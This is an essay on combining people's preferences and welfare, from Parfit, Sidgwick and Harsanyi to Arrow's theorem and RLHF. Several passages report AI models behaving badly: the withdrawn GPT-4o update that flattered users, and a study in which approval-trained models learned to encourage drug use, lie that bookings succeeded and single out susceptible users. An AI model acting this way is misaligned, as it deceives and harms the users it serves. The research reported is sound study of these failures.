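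Parfit called a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, they will cause the aims it gives each of them to be achieved less well than if nobody had. The theory that each person should do what is best for himself is self-defeating in this sense. Parfit thought that true dilemmas between two people are rare, because one person's choice usually affects how the other treats him later. In a large crowd, one person's choice seldom has this effect. Each commuter gets home faster by driving, but if everyone drives, they all travel more slowly than if everyone had taken the bus. When the sea is overfished, each fisherman may do better by trying to catch more, but they all do worse if they all try.

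Parfit rejected the argument that self-interest fails by its own standard and that morality wins even on the egoist's terms. If everyone cooperates, he wrote, "We do better, but each does worse". In the public goods game, a player who gives along with the other three ends with 16, but she would have had 22 if she had kept her money while they gave. The egoist's theory is about what one person should do, given how others will act, and it does not imply that a group of egoists will do well. Sidgwick's egoist can therefore accept these payoffs and remain an egoist.

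She does have a reason to support compulsory contributions, because her payoff rises from 10 to 16 if a law makes all four players give. Parfit noted that self-interested people choosing a code to teach in schools would likewise vote against teaching self-interest. But a reason to vote for a tax is not a reason to contribute when no tax exists. Without a law or some similar change in their situation, cooperation depends on people themselves changing, for example by becoming more altruistic or more reluctant to free-ride.

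The problem can arise even when people are not selfish. Parfit imagined two parents who cannot communicate, each of whom can save either his own child from some harm or the other's child from a greater one. If both protect their own, both children suffer the greater harm. The problem arises from giving different people different aims. A theory that gives everybody one common aim, as utilitarianism does, cannot be self-defeating in this way, since people who all successfully follow it achieve that aim as well as they can. But such a theory assumes a shared aim, and the existence of these dilemmas does not show that people have one.

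### Agents trained on their own reward or on the sum

Developers of learning agents can decide what each agent aims at. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward for its actions, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. When several agents learn together, the developer can reward each one for its own results or give every agent the sum of all the rewards. In the public goods game, contributing a unit lowers the contributor's own reward by 0.6 but raises the sum by 0.6. Agents that learn well will therefore keep everything if they are rewarded for their own results and contribute everything if they are rewarded with the sum.

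Earlier researchers studied this conflict in simple video games called sequential social dilemmas. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes two of them. In Cleanup, agents earn 1 for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, which takes time away from picking. In Harvest, agents that pick too fast destroy the supply. Each agent gains by leaving the cleaning or restraint to others, but even the exploited cooperators earn more than they would if everyone defected. *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2024) later used both games to test methods that adjust each learning step using two training signals, one computed from the agent's own reward and one from the collective reward. The second signal would be unnecessary if the individual signals already led to the collective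 result.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) directly compared the two kinds of reward. A small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, played a two-player game of dividing ten coins. In each round, each player sees only its own hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands determine which player values each coin at 10 and which at 1. The players exchange messages and then claim up to ten coins each. If both claim all ten, they get five each, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the player who values the coins more takes them all, the average is 50.

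Agents trained on their own reward (greedy agents) averaged 27.5, and agents trained on the sum of rewards (cooperators) averaged 49.9. When the researchers paired one of each, the cooperator got only 17.5 and the greedy agent got 50.6. These results have the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, since a greedy agent does better than a cooperator with either kind of partner, though with a cooperating partner it gains less than 1. The mixed pair still earned 68.1 in total, more than the 55 that two greedy agents earned, so the cooperator raised the total even though it earned less itself.

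The higher average shows that training on the sum works, but not that a common goal emerges from separate ones. Piche and colleagues got cooperation by replacing each agent's reward function with the total. An agent in the public goods game that gave the other players' rewards a weight of w would gain −0.6 + 1.2w for each unit it contributed, so it would contribute only if w were more than one half. The developer sets w at 1 by training on the total, and nothing in the four separate rewards requires that value.

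The developer also decides how to compare the players' rewards. If we multiply one player's rewards in the coin game by 100, agents that pursue their own rewards have no reason to play differently, but agents that maximise the sum should give her every coin in every round, even when she values them less. Summing the rewards therefore requires an interpersonal comparison, which the developer made by putting both players' coins on one scale.

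Piche and colleagues also tried a method that keeps each agent's own reward instead of replacing it with the sum. It encourages actions that help the other player when the agent has recently done well and discourages them when it has done badly, which produces something like tit-for-tat. These agents averaged 41.6 with one another and 26.2 against greedy agents, so they were hard to exploit. A new agent trained only on its own reward against one of them learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned it more reward. This is the closest thing to an invisible hand in these experiments, but it needed a partner that developers had trained to reciprocate, and two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play. It also relied on repeated play between two players, where, as Parfit pointed out, cooperating may be in one's own interest because the other player can respond.

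### Agents told to serve the group

A developer or user can also tell an agent to serve the group, but this does not always work. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) reports that some language models disregard collective outcomes even when they are told to cooperate and lose nothing by helping. Tiny rewards for helping improved the behaviour of models that understood the task but had not cooperated.

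In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three repeated games and turn them into code. Some prompts asked for a collective attitude and others for a selfish one, which made a large difference. In a public goods game, Claude's collective strategies cooperated 68% of the time and its selfish ones 8%. Gemini's figures were 39% and 14%.

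Players who aimed for the collective good did not always achieve it. In another game, every player receives a benefit of 2 if at least half the group contributes, and each contribution costs 1. The total is highest when exactly half contribute, since any further contribution is wasted. Groups made up entirely of collective strategies contributed too much because the players could not communicate to decide who should hold back. Parfit's claim that people with a common aim cannot defeat it applies only to people who successfully pursue that aim, and these players did not.

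Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who were more likely to copy another user's model and attitude if that user had earned more. In the public goods game with groups of four, 40% of users ended up with collective strategies, and welfare reached 65% of the way from the worst possible total to the best. In groups of 64, only 11% did, and welfare fell to 4%. Results were also poor in large groups in the other two games, at 23% for the threshold game and 15% for the shared-resource game. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some of them happen to consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn enough for others to copy them. The simulation leaves out habit, loyalty and users' concern for one another, so it does not predict how people will use AI assistants. But it does show how users who judge an assistant only by what it earns them can undo an instruction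 to serve the group.

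## Whether what people choose or approve is good for them

In a public goods game we know what each player gains, because the experimenter sets the payoffs. Elsewhere we usually have to infer people's gains from what they choose, say or click on. If that inference is wrong, no aggregation rule can correct it, because the rule only combines the numbers that go into it.

### Desire with full foresight

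In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick considered Thomas Hobbes's view that a man calls good whatever he desires. Sidgwick limited this to what a man desires for himself and for its own sake, but even then people often desire what they know is bad for them. A man may want champagne that he knows will disagree with him, or revenge when he knows that his true interest lies in reconciliation. The drinker expects to feel ill, but because he doesn't feel ill yet, the prospect doesn't weaken his desire enough. Even when what we want has no bad effects, it may disappoint us when we get it. Sidgwick concluded that being desired makes something only an "apparent good".

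He therefore defined the desirable as what a person would desire if he thought he could get it and could perfectly foresee, emotionally as well as intellectually, what having it would be like. The first condition matters because prudent people learn to stop wanting what they can't get, such as perfect health, without judging it any less good.

A person's good on the whole also depends on the consequences of his choice. Sidgwick denied that we can test for it by asking whether the person later regrets the choice, because some conduct changes people so that they come to want a lesser good more than a greater one. For example, a man who lives until death as a "contented pig" never regrets it. Sidgwick therefore considered defining a person's good as what he would want *now* if he accurately foresaw and vividly imagined the consequences of every course open to him. He thought this definition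 was intelligible, though complicated, and noted that it relies only on facts about actual or hypothetical desires. He preferred a definition that also mentions reason, on which a person's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason and he considered only his own existence.

Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* makes a similar proposal for economics. A person's *informed preferences* are those he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Harsanyi imagined Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than medicine A. Ron's actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi thought that welfare economics and ethics should base a person's utility on his informed preferences.

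This approach leaves the final say with the person. If a drug addict decides after careful reflection that he would be better off without the drug, that is his informed preference, even if he often gives in to the urge. Harsanyi held that we must also accept the opposite decision if the addict reaches it after equally careful reflection. Harsanyi also set aside what he called spurious preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion to wash his hands all day, or a fashionable taste that someone pretends to have until he believes in it himself.

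The disadvantage is that nobody can observe an informed preference. A doctor can work out Ron's, because Ron obviously wants to recover and the facts about the medicines are known. It is much harder to say what a stranger would want from a career or a marriage if she knew everything relevant, and an observer who tries may report what he would want himself.

### Preferences that adapt to hardship

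More information may not help if hardship has changed what a person wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) credits Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum with the point that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. Suppose Tess grew up where girls did not go to school, and she now says she has no wish to read. If we add up preferences, teaching her to read contributes almost nothing to the total. Adding up preferences therefore directs help away from people who have gone without something for so long that they no longer ask for it.

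Sidgwick's definition of the desirable deals with part of the problem. If Tess gave up on reading only because she thought she would never get the chance, we can ask what she would want if a free class opened next door. But if she has come to believe that reading is unsuitable for women, she may refuse the class even after learning all about it. Sidgwick dealt with the contented pig by asking what the man would have wanted beforehand. Tess has no earlier wishes to consult, because she formed her wishes in the conditions that limited them.

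To say that reading would still be good for her, we have to appeal to something other than her preferences, perhaps a list of things that improve anyone's life. The danger is that someone could use such a list to overrule a woman who knows exactly what schooling offers and prefers another way of life.

### Choices made from commitment

Sen's essay "Rational Fools" (1977) gives a different reason not to infer welfare from choice. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, write that its argument depends on distinguishing narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Someone acts from sympathy when other people's fortunes affect her own welfare. She acts from commitment when she chooses something that she expects to leave her worse off than another available option. In Sen's example, your concern about torture is sympathy if hearing about it makes you feel sick,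 and commitment if it doesn't make you feel worse off but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's remark that a choice may be a compromise among considerations, "of which personal welfare may be just one".

A player in the public goods game who puts all her money in the pot while the other three keep theirs ends with 4, when she could have had 10. If she gave because she thought it was her duty, an economist would be wrong to infer from her choice that giving was better for her. The economist could instead define her utility as whatever her choices maximise. That definition is consistent, but a sum of such utilities is no longer a sum of welfare.

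Harsanyi's correction doesn't help here, because the player has made no mistake. She knows the payoffs and would give again. A preference can therefore be fully informed and still be weak evidence of what is good for the person who has it.

### Which preferences belong in the total

One response is to leave preferences about other people out of the total. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued for this in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), as BLTC Research's *Preference* outlines. He called people's preferences about themselves *personal* and their preferences about what others do or get *external*, and he thought that counting the external ones was double counting.

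We can adapt one of his examples to see why. A council can build either a swimming pool, which would benefit Ruth by 3, or a theatre, which would benefit Tess by 4. Sam would use neither, so the theatre has the larger total. But suppose Sam admires swimmers and wants Ruth to have her pool, and we give his wish a weight of 2. The pool now wins by 5 to 4, because Ruth's swimming has counted once through her own preference and again through Sam's. The pool would also win if Sam cared nothing for swimming but thought theatres immoral, and Tess would then lose because of his opinion of how she lives.

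A critic can reply that no one's wish counts twice. Ruth's wish and Sam's each count once, and a council that ignores Sam's wish counts him as less than one person. I think this reply is right about the arithmetic but doesn't answer Dworkin's concern about equality.

How much Tess's gain matters now depends on what other people think of her. If ten people felt as Sam does, she would have to gain more than 23 from the theatre to outweigh Ruth's 3. Dworkin doubted that a legislature could separate the two kinds of preference in practice, since a vote mixes them. He defended individual rights partly as a protection against external preferences.

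The economist Yew-Kwang Ng draws a slightly different line, arguing that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for others' welfare, whether kind or malicious, where it does not affect their own feelings. On this view, Sam's bare wish for Ruth to have a pool does not count, but any pleasure he takes in her swimming does, because it is part of his own welfare. The total remains a measure of welfare, but it also includes the pleasure a bully takes in his victim's misery.

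In a 1977 article, Harsanyi argued that preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice should be excluded from the social total, even when they are well informed. Without a rule like this, a large enough crowd could justify any cruelty. If a victim loses 500 units of utility and each spectator gains 1, then 501 spectators are enough. Harsanyi reasoned that our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another.

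Most people would agree that a sadist's preferences should be excluded, but this is a moral judgement, and moral judgements were supposed to come from the sum. A sadist's pleasure may be as intense and well informed as anyone else's, so we can't exclude it by saying that it doesn't benefit him. To exclude it, we must first decide that some benefits should not count. People can also dispute which preferences to exclude. A tenant's resentment of a rich landlord might be envy or an objection to injustice, and we cannot tell which without a view about what landlords are entitled to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find the same difficulty with preferences that change over time or under social pressure. One person then has several possible rankings, and choosing between them requires further moral premises.

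Harsanyi could accept this. He never claimed that utilitarianism has no moral premises, and he could say that goodwill supports both excluding malicious preferences and giving people equal weight in the sum. That would avoid circular reasoning, provided that the case for goodwill does not depend on the total. But the total would then no longer be a neutral way to settle disputes between people who disagree about which benefits count.

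### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies have to choose between signals on a large scale. In 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether this ranking gave users what they said they wanted in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

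Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread), but rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, and it left readers feeling angrier and happier. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. So for political tweets, the algorithm that increased time spent did slightly worse on users' stated preferences.

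The team then built a third list for each user from the ten tweets that user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's list, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the user's opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. On reflection, people may therefore favour a feed that confirms what they already believe, which is not obviously better for them.

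Milli and colleagues had only about twenty tweets per user to rearrange, and half of those came from the engagement algorithm. Their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time, so they could not tell which list would have made anyone's life go better.

### A chatbot update that test users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

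OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early view was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably added to the shift towards sycophancy.

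Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It later called this the wrong decision. User approval was both part of the training reward and a reason for release, so the release test was poorly suited to catching a fault that the reward had encouraged.

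This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up data or measure harm to users. It also does not show that feedback is useless. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and recognised the problem by Sunday, partly from user feedback.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when a user regrets bad advice a week later. It would not help a user who has grown so used to flattery that he wants nothing else and is as contented as Sidgwick's pig.

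### Training a model on its users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what happens when a model learns mainly from user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by language models, who rated its answers. The team then retrained it to produce more answers like those with very good ratings and fewer like those with very bad ones. In all four settings, the model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

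| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user feels tempted by drugs, violence or theft | Support for the temptation | To encourage it |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
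| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each of these failures, approval diverges from welfare for a different reason. The tempted user resembles Sidgwick's champagne drinker. The traveller resembles Harsanyi's Ron, because he approves only as long as he believes something false. The undecided user has no settled preference at first, and the model influences the one he forms. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) generalizes this last case: if interaction helps to create people's preferences, a system that satisfies them may have respected its users or may have shaped what they want, and measuring preference satisfaction doesn't show which.

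In the first setting, Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated users reward sound advice. When only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from the descriptions of their character and gave harmful encouragement only to them. Suppose the model has 100 users, two of them susceptible. If it gives everyone sound advice, 98 approve. Total approval rises to 100 if it tells the other two what they want to hear, although those two are worse off and nobody is better off. Collecting feedback from more users would not solve this, because the model can treat each kind of user differently.

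Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model replaced its lies with subtler attempts to put the traveller off. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change, and did not change at all when only 2% of users were susceptible. When the team had a trained model reason before it answered, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

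All the users were simulated, and another language model judged most of the harm. The team admits that the setting with the undecided user was unrealistic. It found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, but those were also small and date from 2024. The experiments show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in commercial products. Paid annotators are harder to exploit this way, since a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer.

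### Whether preferences should be the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that satisfying preferences should not be an AI system's ultimate goal. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and a record of which option someone prefers leaves those reasons out. Without them, a developer cannot tell how the preference should extend to a new case. People may also have no preference between two options without considering them equally good, as when someone must decide whether to stay poor in a democracy or move to a richer country without political freedom. Giving each option a single score cannot represent this, because one score must be higher or the two must be equal.

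They regard informed preferences as only a partial solution. People can change what they value by adopting a new way of life, or by adapting to an oppressive or addictive environment, and their later preferences may be no better informed than their earlier ones. A system that serves whatever a person currently prefers may shift those preferences in undesirable ways. To avoid this, its developers need to know which changes are legitimate, and they cannot determine that from the person's preferences.

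Another difficulty with pooling many people's preferences is that their answers may not concern welfare at all. If most users tell developers they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, that may be good evidence about their immediate enjoyment but poor evidence about whether the model ought to generate them. When developers ask which answer is more harmful, a majority that is insensitive to some form of discrimination can outvote the people who suffer from it.

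Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that each system should instead follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A good assistant, for example, would admit that it is unsure what a person wants, help with a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and sometimes put the person's values ahead of an immediate request. It would also refuse to harm others on the user's behalf.

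Defenders of preference-based methods can agree with much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward can work for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or solving homework problems, where people are willing to trade one consideration against another. They also accept preferences as evidence of what people value. A defender can add that there is often no better evidence, and that researchers usually discover a misleading signal by comparing it with another. Milli and colleagues checked engagement against survey answers, and OpenAI's expert testers noticed problems that its user ratings had not revealed. Developers who stop deferring to what people want also risk imposing their own idea of a good life. Harsanyi avoided this risk by leaving the decision to the addict's own reflection.

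Standards for a role do not remove the need for such evidence either. Developers still have to learn from people what a good assistant would do, and people disagree about that too. Where people have not agreed, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow developers to use the norms they *would* agree on, but these are no easier to observe than informed preferences.

This reply treats preferences as evidence of what is good for people, so they can be discounted when there is reason to think they are misleading. If a model wins over the last two of its 100 users by encouraging them to take drugs, a developer whose goal is approval has no reason to object. A developer who treats approval only as evidence of what is good for users would give those two ratings very little weight, because the model got them by telling two susceptible people what they wanted to hear.

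## Combining rankings: majority cycles, Borda and Arrow's theorem

Suppose people's rankings are good evidence of what is good for them, because everyone is well informed, ranks the options by how they would affect their own life, and reports the ranking honestly. The rankings still record only order, so there are no amounts to add up. Majority voting doesn't need amounts, and with two options and an odd number of voters it always produces a winner, but with three options it may not.

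### Majority cycles

A town has money for a clinic, a library or a park, and its three voters rank them as follows:

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Clinic | Library | Park |
| Sam | Library | Park | Clinic |
| Tess | Park | Clinic | Library |

Ruth and Tess prefer the clinic to the library, Ruth and Sam prefer the library to the park, and Sam and Tess prefer the park to the clinic. This pattern, which Condorcet discovered in 1785, is a majority cycle. Whichever the town builds, two of its three voters would have preferred the same alternative.

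Each voter is consistent. Ruth prefers the clinic to the library and the library to the park, so she also prefers the clinic to the park. The same reasoning fails for majorities because the voters in each majority differ. The two voters who prefer the clinic to the library and the two who prefer the library to the park have only Ruth in common, so only Ruth has to prefer the clinic to the park. Sidgwick doubted that an aggregate of people could have a desire that none of its members has. In this town, the three majority preferences form a cycle that no consistent voter could have.

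The cycle also makes the result depend on the order of the votes. Suppose the town votes on two of the options and then puts the winner against the third. If it starts with the clinic and the library, the clinic wins but then loses to the park. If it starts with the library and the park, it ends up with the clinic, and if it starts with the park and the clinic, it ends up with the library. Whoever sets the order therefore picks the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow later said that one reason to want a group ranking without cycles is that a collective choice should not depend on the path that led to it.

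### The Borda rule

Borda proposed using each voter's whole ranking. Under the Borda rule, an option gets one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it, and the option with the most points wins. In the town, each option gets 3 points, so the cycle becomes a three-way tie.

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use an example in which the rule has a stranger result to criticise RLHF, which they take to be in effect the Borda rule. Five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

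| Colour | Points from the two | Points from the three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 7 |
| Blue | 2 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 6 |
| Green | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 |

Red wins, although blue is the favourite of three of the five voters. If we remove green, each voter has only one point to give, and blue beats red by 3 to 2. Green could not have won, because all five voters prefer red to it, but whether red or blue wins depends on whether green is on the list.

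This happens because two voters rank green between red and blue, so each gives red 2 points more than blue. The other three rank blue directly above red, so each gives blue only 1 point more. Red therefore gains 4 points on blue and loses 3.

A defender of the rule could say that red is the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last. People who put another option between two colours may tend to care more about the difference, but the number of options in between is poor evidence of how much they care. If the list had two shades of green instead of one, each of the two voters would give red 3 points more than blue, though they would feel no differently about either colour.

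Voters can also exploit the rule. If two of the three who favour blue pretend to prefer green to red, red falls to 5 points and blue wins with 6. According to a story repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Borda replied to this objection that he had designed his scheme for honest people.

### What Arrow proved

Condorcet and Borda studied particular rules. Arrow instead listed conditions that a rule for combining rankings might have to meet, and asked which rules meet all of them. In their modern form, the conditions are:

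1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. **Pareto condition.** If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
4. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
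5. **Non-dictatorship.** There is no single person whose every preference between two options becomes the group's, whatever the others prefer.

Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three options and two voters. Majority voting meets all of them except social ordering. The Borda rule fails only independence, and a rule that copies Ruth's ranking fails only non-dictatorship.

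Arrow's independence condition concerns changes in people's rankings of a fixed set of options. It is easy to confuse with the requirement that removing one option should not change how the others compare, and Arrow himself illustrated it with a case of removal, in which a candidate dies after the poll. The Borda rule violates independence because blue overtook red when two voters moved green up their lists, although no voter had changed the order of red and blue.

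### How the proof works

For rankings without ties, *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) gives a proof that finds a cycle like Condorcet's in every rule that meets the other conditions. A bloc of voters *prevails* if the group ranking matches the bloc's preference between two options whenever its members all agree and everyone else has the opposite preference.

A bloc that prevails on one pair of options must prevail on every pair. Suppose Ruth and Tess prevail when they prefer the clinic to the library and Sam doesn't. Suppose also that everyone prefers the library to the park. The Pareto condition then puts the library above the park in the group ranking, so a consistent ranking must put the clinic above the park, even if Sam prefers the park to the clinic. By independence, this result can't depend on where anyone places the library. So Ruth and Tess also prevail on the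 clinic and the park, and similar steps extend this to the other pairs.

We can therefore describe the whole rule by listing which blocs prevail. Whenever the voters split into two blocs, one of the two prevails. In the rest of the argument, we look for a smallest prevailing bloc, one that contains no smaller prevailing bloc.

1. Suppose this bloc has at least two members, say Ruth and Tess. Neither prevails alone, so everyone except Ruth prevails against her, and everyone except Tess prevails against Tess.
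2. Give the three voters their rankings from the town. Ruth and Tess prevail on the clinic over the library, Ruth and Sam on the library over the park, and Sam and Tess on the park over the clinic. The result is a cycle. In a larger population, we split the bloc in two, give one part Ruth's ranking and the other Tess's, and give everyone outside the bloc Sam's.
3. So the smallest bloc must have one member, say Ruth. If she is not a dictator, some bloc without her also prevails.
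4. Now let Ruth alone prefer the clinic to the library, let that other bloc alone prefer the library to the park, and let everyone prefer the park to the clinic. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the result is again a cycle. So Ruth must be a dictator.

*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) extends this proof to rankings with ties. It also shows that, if a rule meets all the conditions except social ordering, some combination of rankings produces a cycle that runs through every option. Such a cycle leaves the group with no best option, whereas a cycle among only three options could lie below a fourth that beats them all.

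### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem proves that no rule meets all five conditions for every possible set of rankings. The political scientist William Riker took it to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, but it doesn't prove that much, because many sets of rankings cause no trouble. If everybody in the town ranked the clinic first, for example, it would be perverse to deny that the town preferred the clinic.

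Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, also warn against concluding that decisions cannot rest on direct input from the public. They argue that the conditions a rule should meet depend on the decision. Arrow called his conditions value judgements, so someone can reject one without making a logical error.

Some conditions are not worth giving up, though. The economist James Buchanan complained that Arrow expected groups to be consistent in the way individuals are. We could relax social ordering a little by requiring only the group's strict preferences to be consistent, not its ties. But Allan Gibbard showed that every rule that meets this weaker requirement and Arrow's other conditions gives power to an oligarchy. The group follows the oligarchs when they all agree, and any one of them can block a preference that goes against his own. If everybody is an oligarch,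 the group prefers one option to another only when everyone does. Such a rule would declare a tie between A and B, because Ruth and Sam wanted A and Tess wanted B.

Conitzer and colleagues point out that a theorem similar to Arrow's applies to rules that only pick a winner, so a town that builds only one thing still faces the problem, even though it might not need a full ranking.

### When preferences have a common structure

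Sometimes we know in advance that certain combinations of rankings won't occur. Suppose the town has settled on the library and must now decide whether to spend a little, a moderate amount or a lot on it. Ruth wants to spend as little as possible, and Tess as much as possible. Sam prefers a moderate amount, then a lot, then a little. These preferences are *single-peaked*, because we can arrange the options on a line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction.

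Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting always produces a ranking. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are lined up by their favourites. Here the median voter is Sam. If someone proposes spending less than Sam wants, he and everyone who wants to spend more will vote against it, and they are a majority. A proposal to spend more fails in the same way, because Sam and everyone who wants to spend less are also a majority.

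The clinic, the library and the park don't fit on any such line, because the middle option would never be anyone's last choice, and each of the three is somebody's last choice.

Preferences about how to divide something do not fit either. Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tess vote on how to divide 100 pounds among themselves. Ruth and Sam propose taking 50 each. Tess proposes 60 for Sam and 40 for herself, and Sam votes with her because he gains 10. Ruth then proposes 60 for Tess and 40 for herself, which Tess supports. But Ruth and Sam both prefer their original proposal, so they can bring it back and win. A cycle can therefore arise when all the voters know exactly what they would gain and care only about their own money.

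Discussion can help when people disagree about what is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes brings preferences closer to being single-peaked. Discussion is less likely to help with the 100 pounds, since the three already agree on what is at stake and each wants more of it.

### Giving up independence

Conitzer and colleagues read the research since Arrow as showing that, in general, a rule based on rankings must weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. Weakening independence may not be much of a loss. Gerry Mackie objected that the alternatives Arrow called irrelevant may be relevant in the ordinary sense. In the 2000 American presidential election, Arrow's condition would have required a group ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, even though he was also on the ballot.

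But many rules violate independence, and they can disagree, as they do on Conitzer and colleagues' 23 ballots. With the options called X, Y and Z, the ballots are:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z |
| 4 | X, Z, Y |
| 9 | Y, Z, X |
| 4 | Z, X, Y |
| 2 | Z, Y, X |

Under the Borda rule, Z wins with 25 points, against 24 for Y and 20 for X. Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 12 votes to 11. The ranked pairs method starts from the majority cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. It drops the narrowest victory, X's over Y, so Y comes first. Each rule has a sensible rationale, and the 23 rankings don't show which winner is the group's real choice. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose instead that the group choose at random when there is a cycle, with probabilities that depend on the sizes of the majorities.

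### Asking for more than a ranking

Voters could also provide more information. Suppose the five people grade each colour as good, acceptable or poor, and the group ranks colours by their median grade, the middle one when the five are listed in order. The two who prefer red grade it good, green acceptable and blue poor. The other three grade blue good, red acceptable and green poor. Blue's median grade is good and red's is acceptable, so blue wins whether or not green is on the list.

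With an odd number of voters, median grading meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. But this depends on how people use the grades. If the two voters call red good only because it is the best colour available, their grades may change when the list does. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed a more refined version of the method, insist that voters share a common language of grades. Michael Morreau has shown that if people may differ widely in what they require for a given grade, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a close variant of Arrow's result holds. So median grading also needs a form of interpersonal comparison, because one voter's "good" has to mean roughly the same as another's. Cardinal utilities would give still more information, but Amartya Sen proved that they avoid the impossibility only if we can compare them between people.

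### Sen's liberal paradox

These responses all keep the Pareto condition, which seems the hardest to reject because nobody is left to object when every member of a group prefers one option to another. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that even this condition can conflict with a very modest amount of personal freedom. He started from the idea that you should be free to paint your walls pink or sleep on your belly, even if most people would prefer you not to. To represent this freedom, his theorem assumes only that at least two people can each decide the group's preference between one pair of options.

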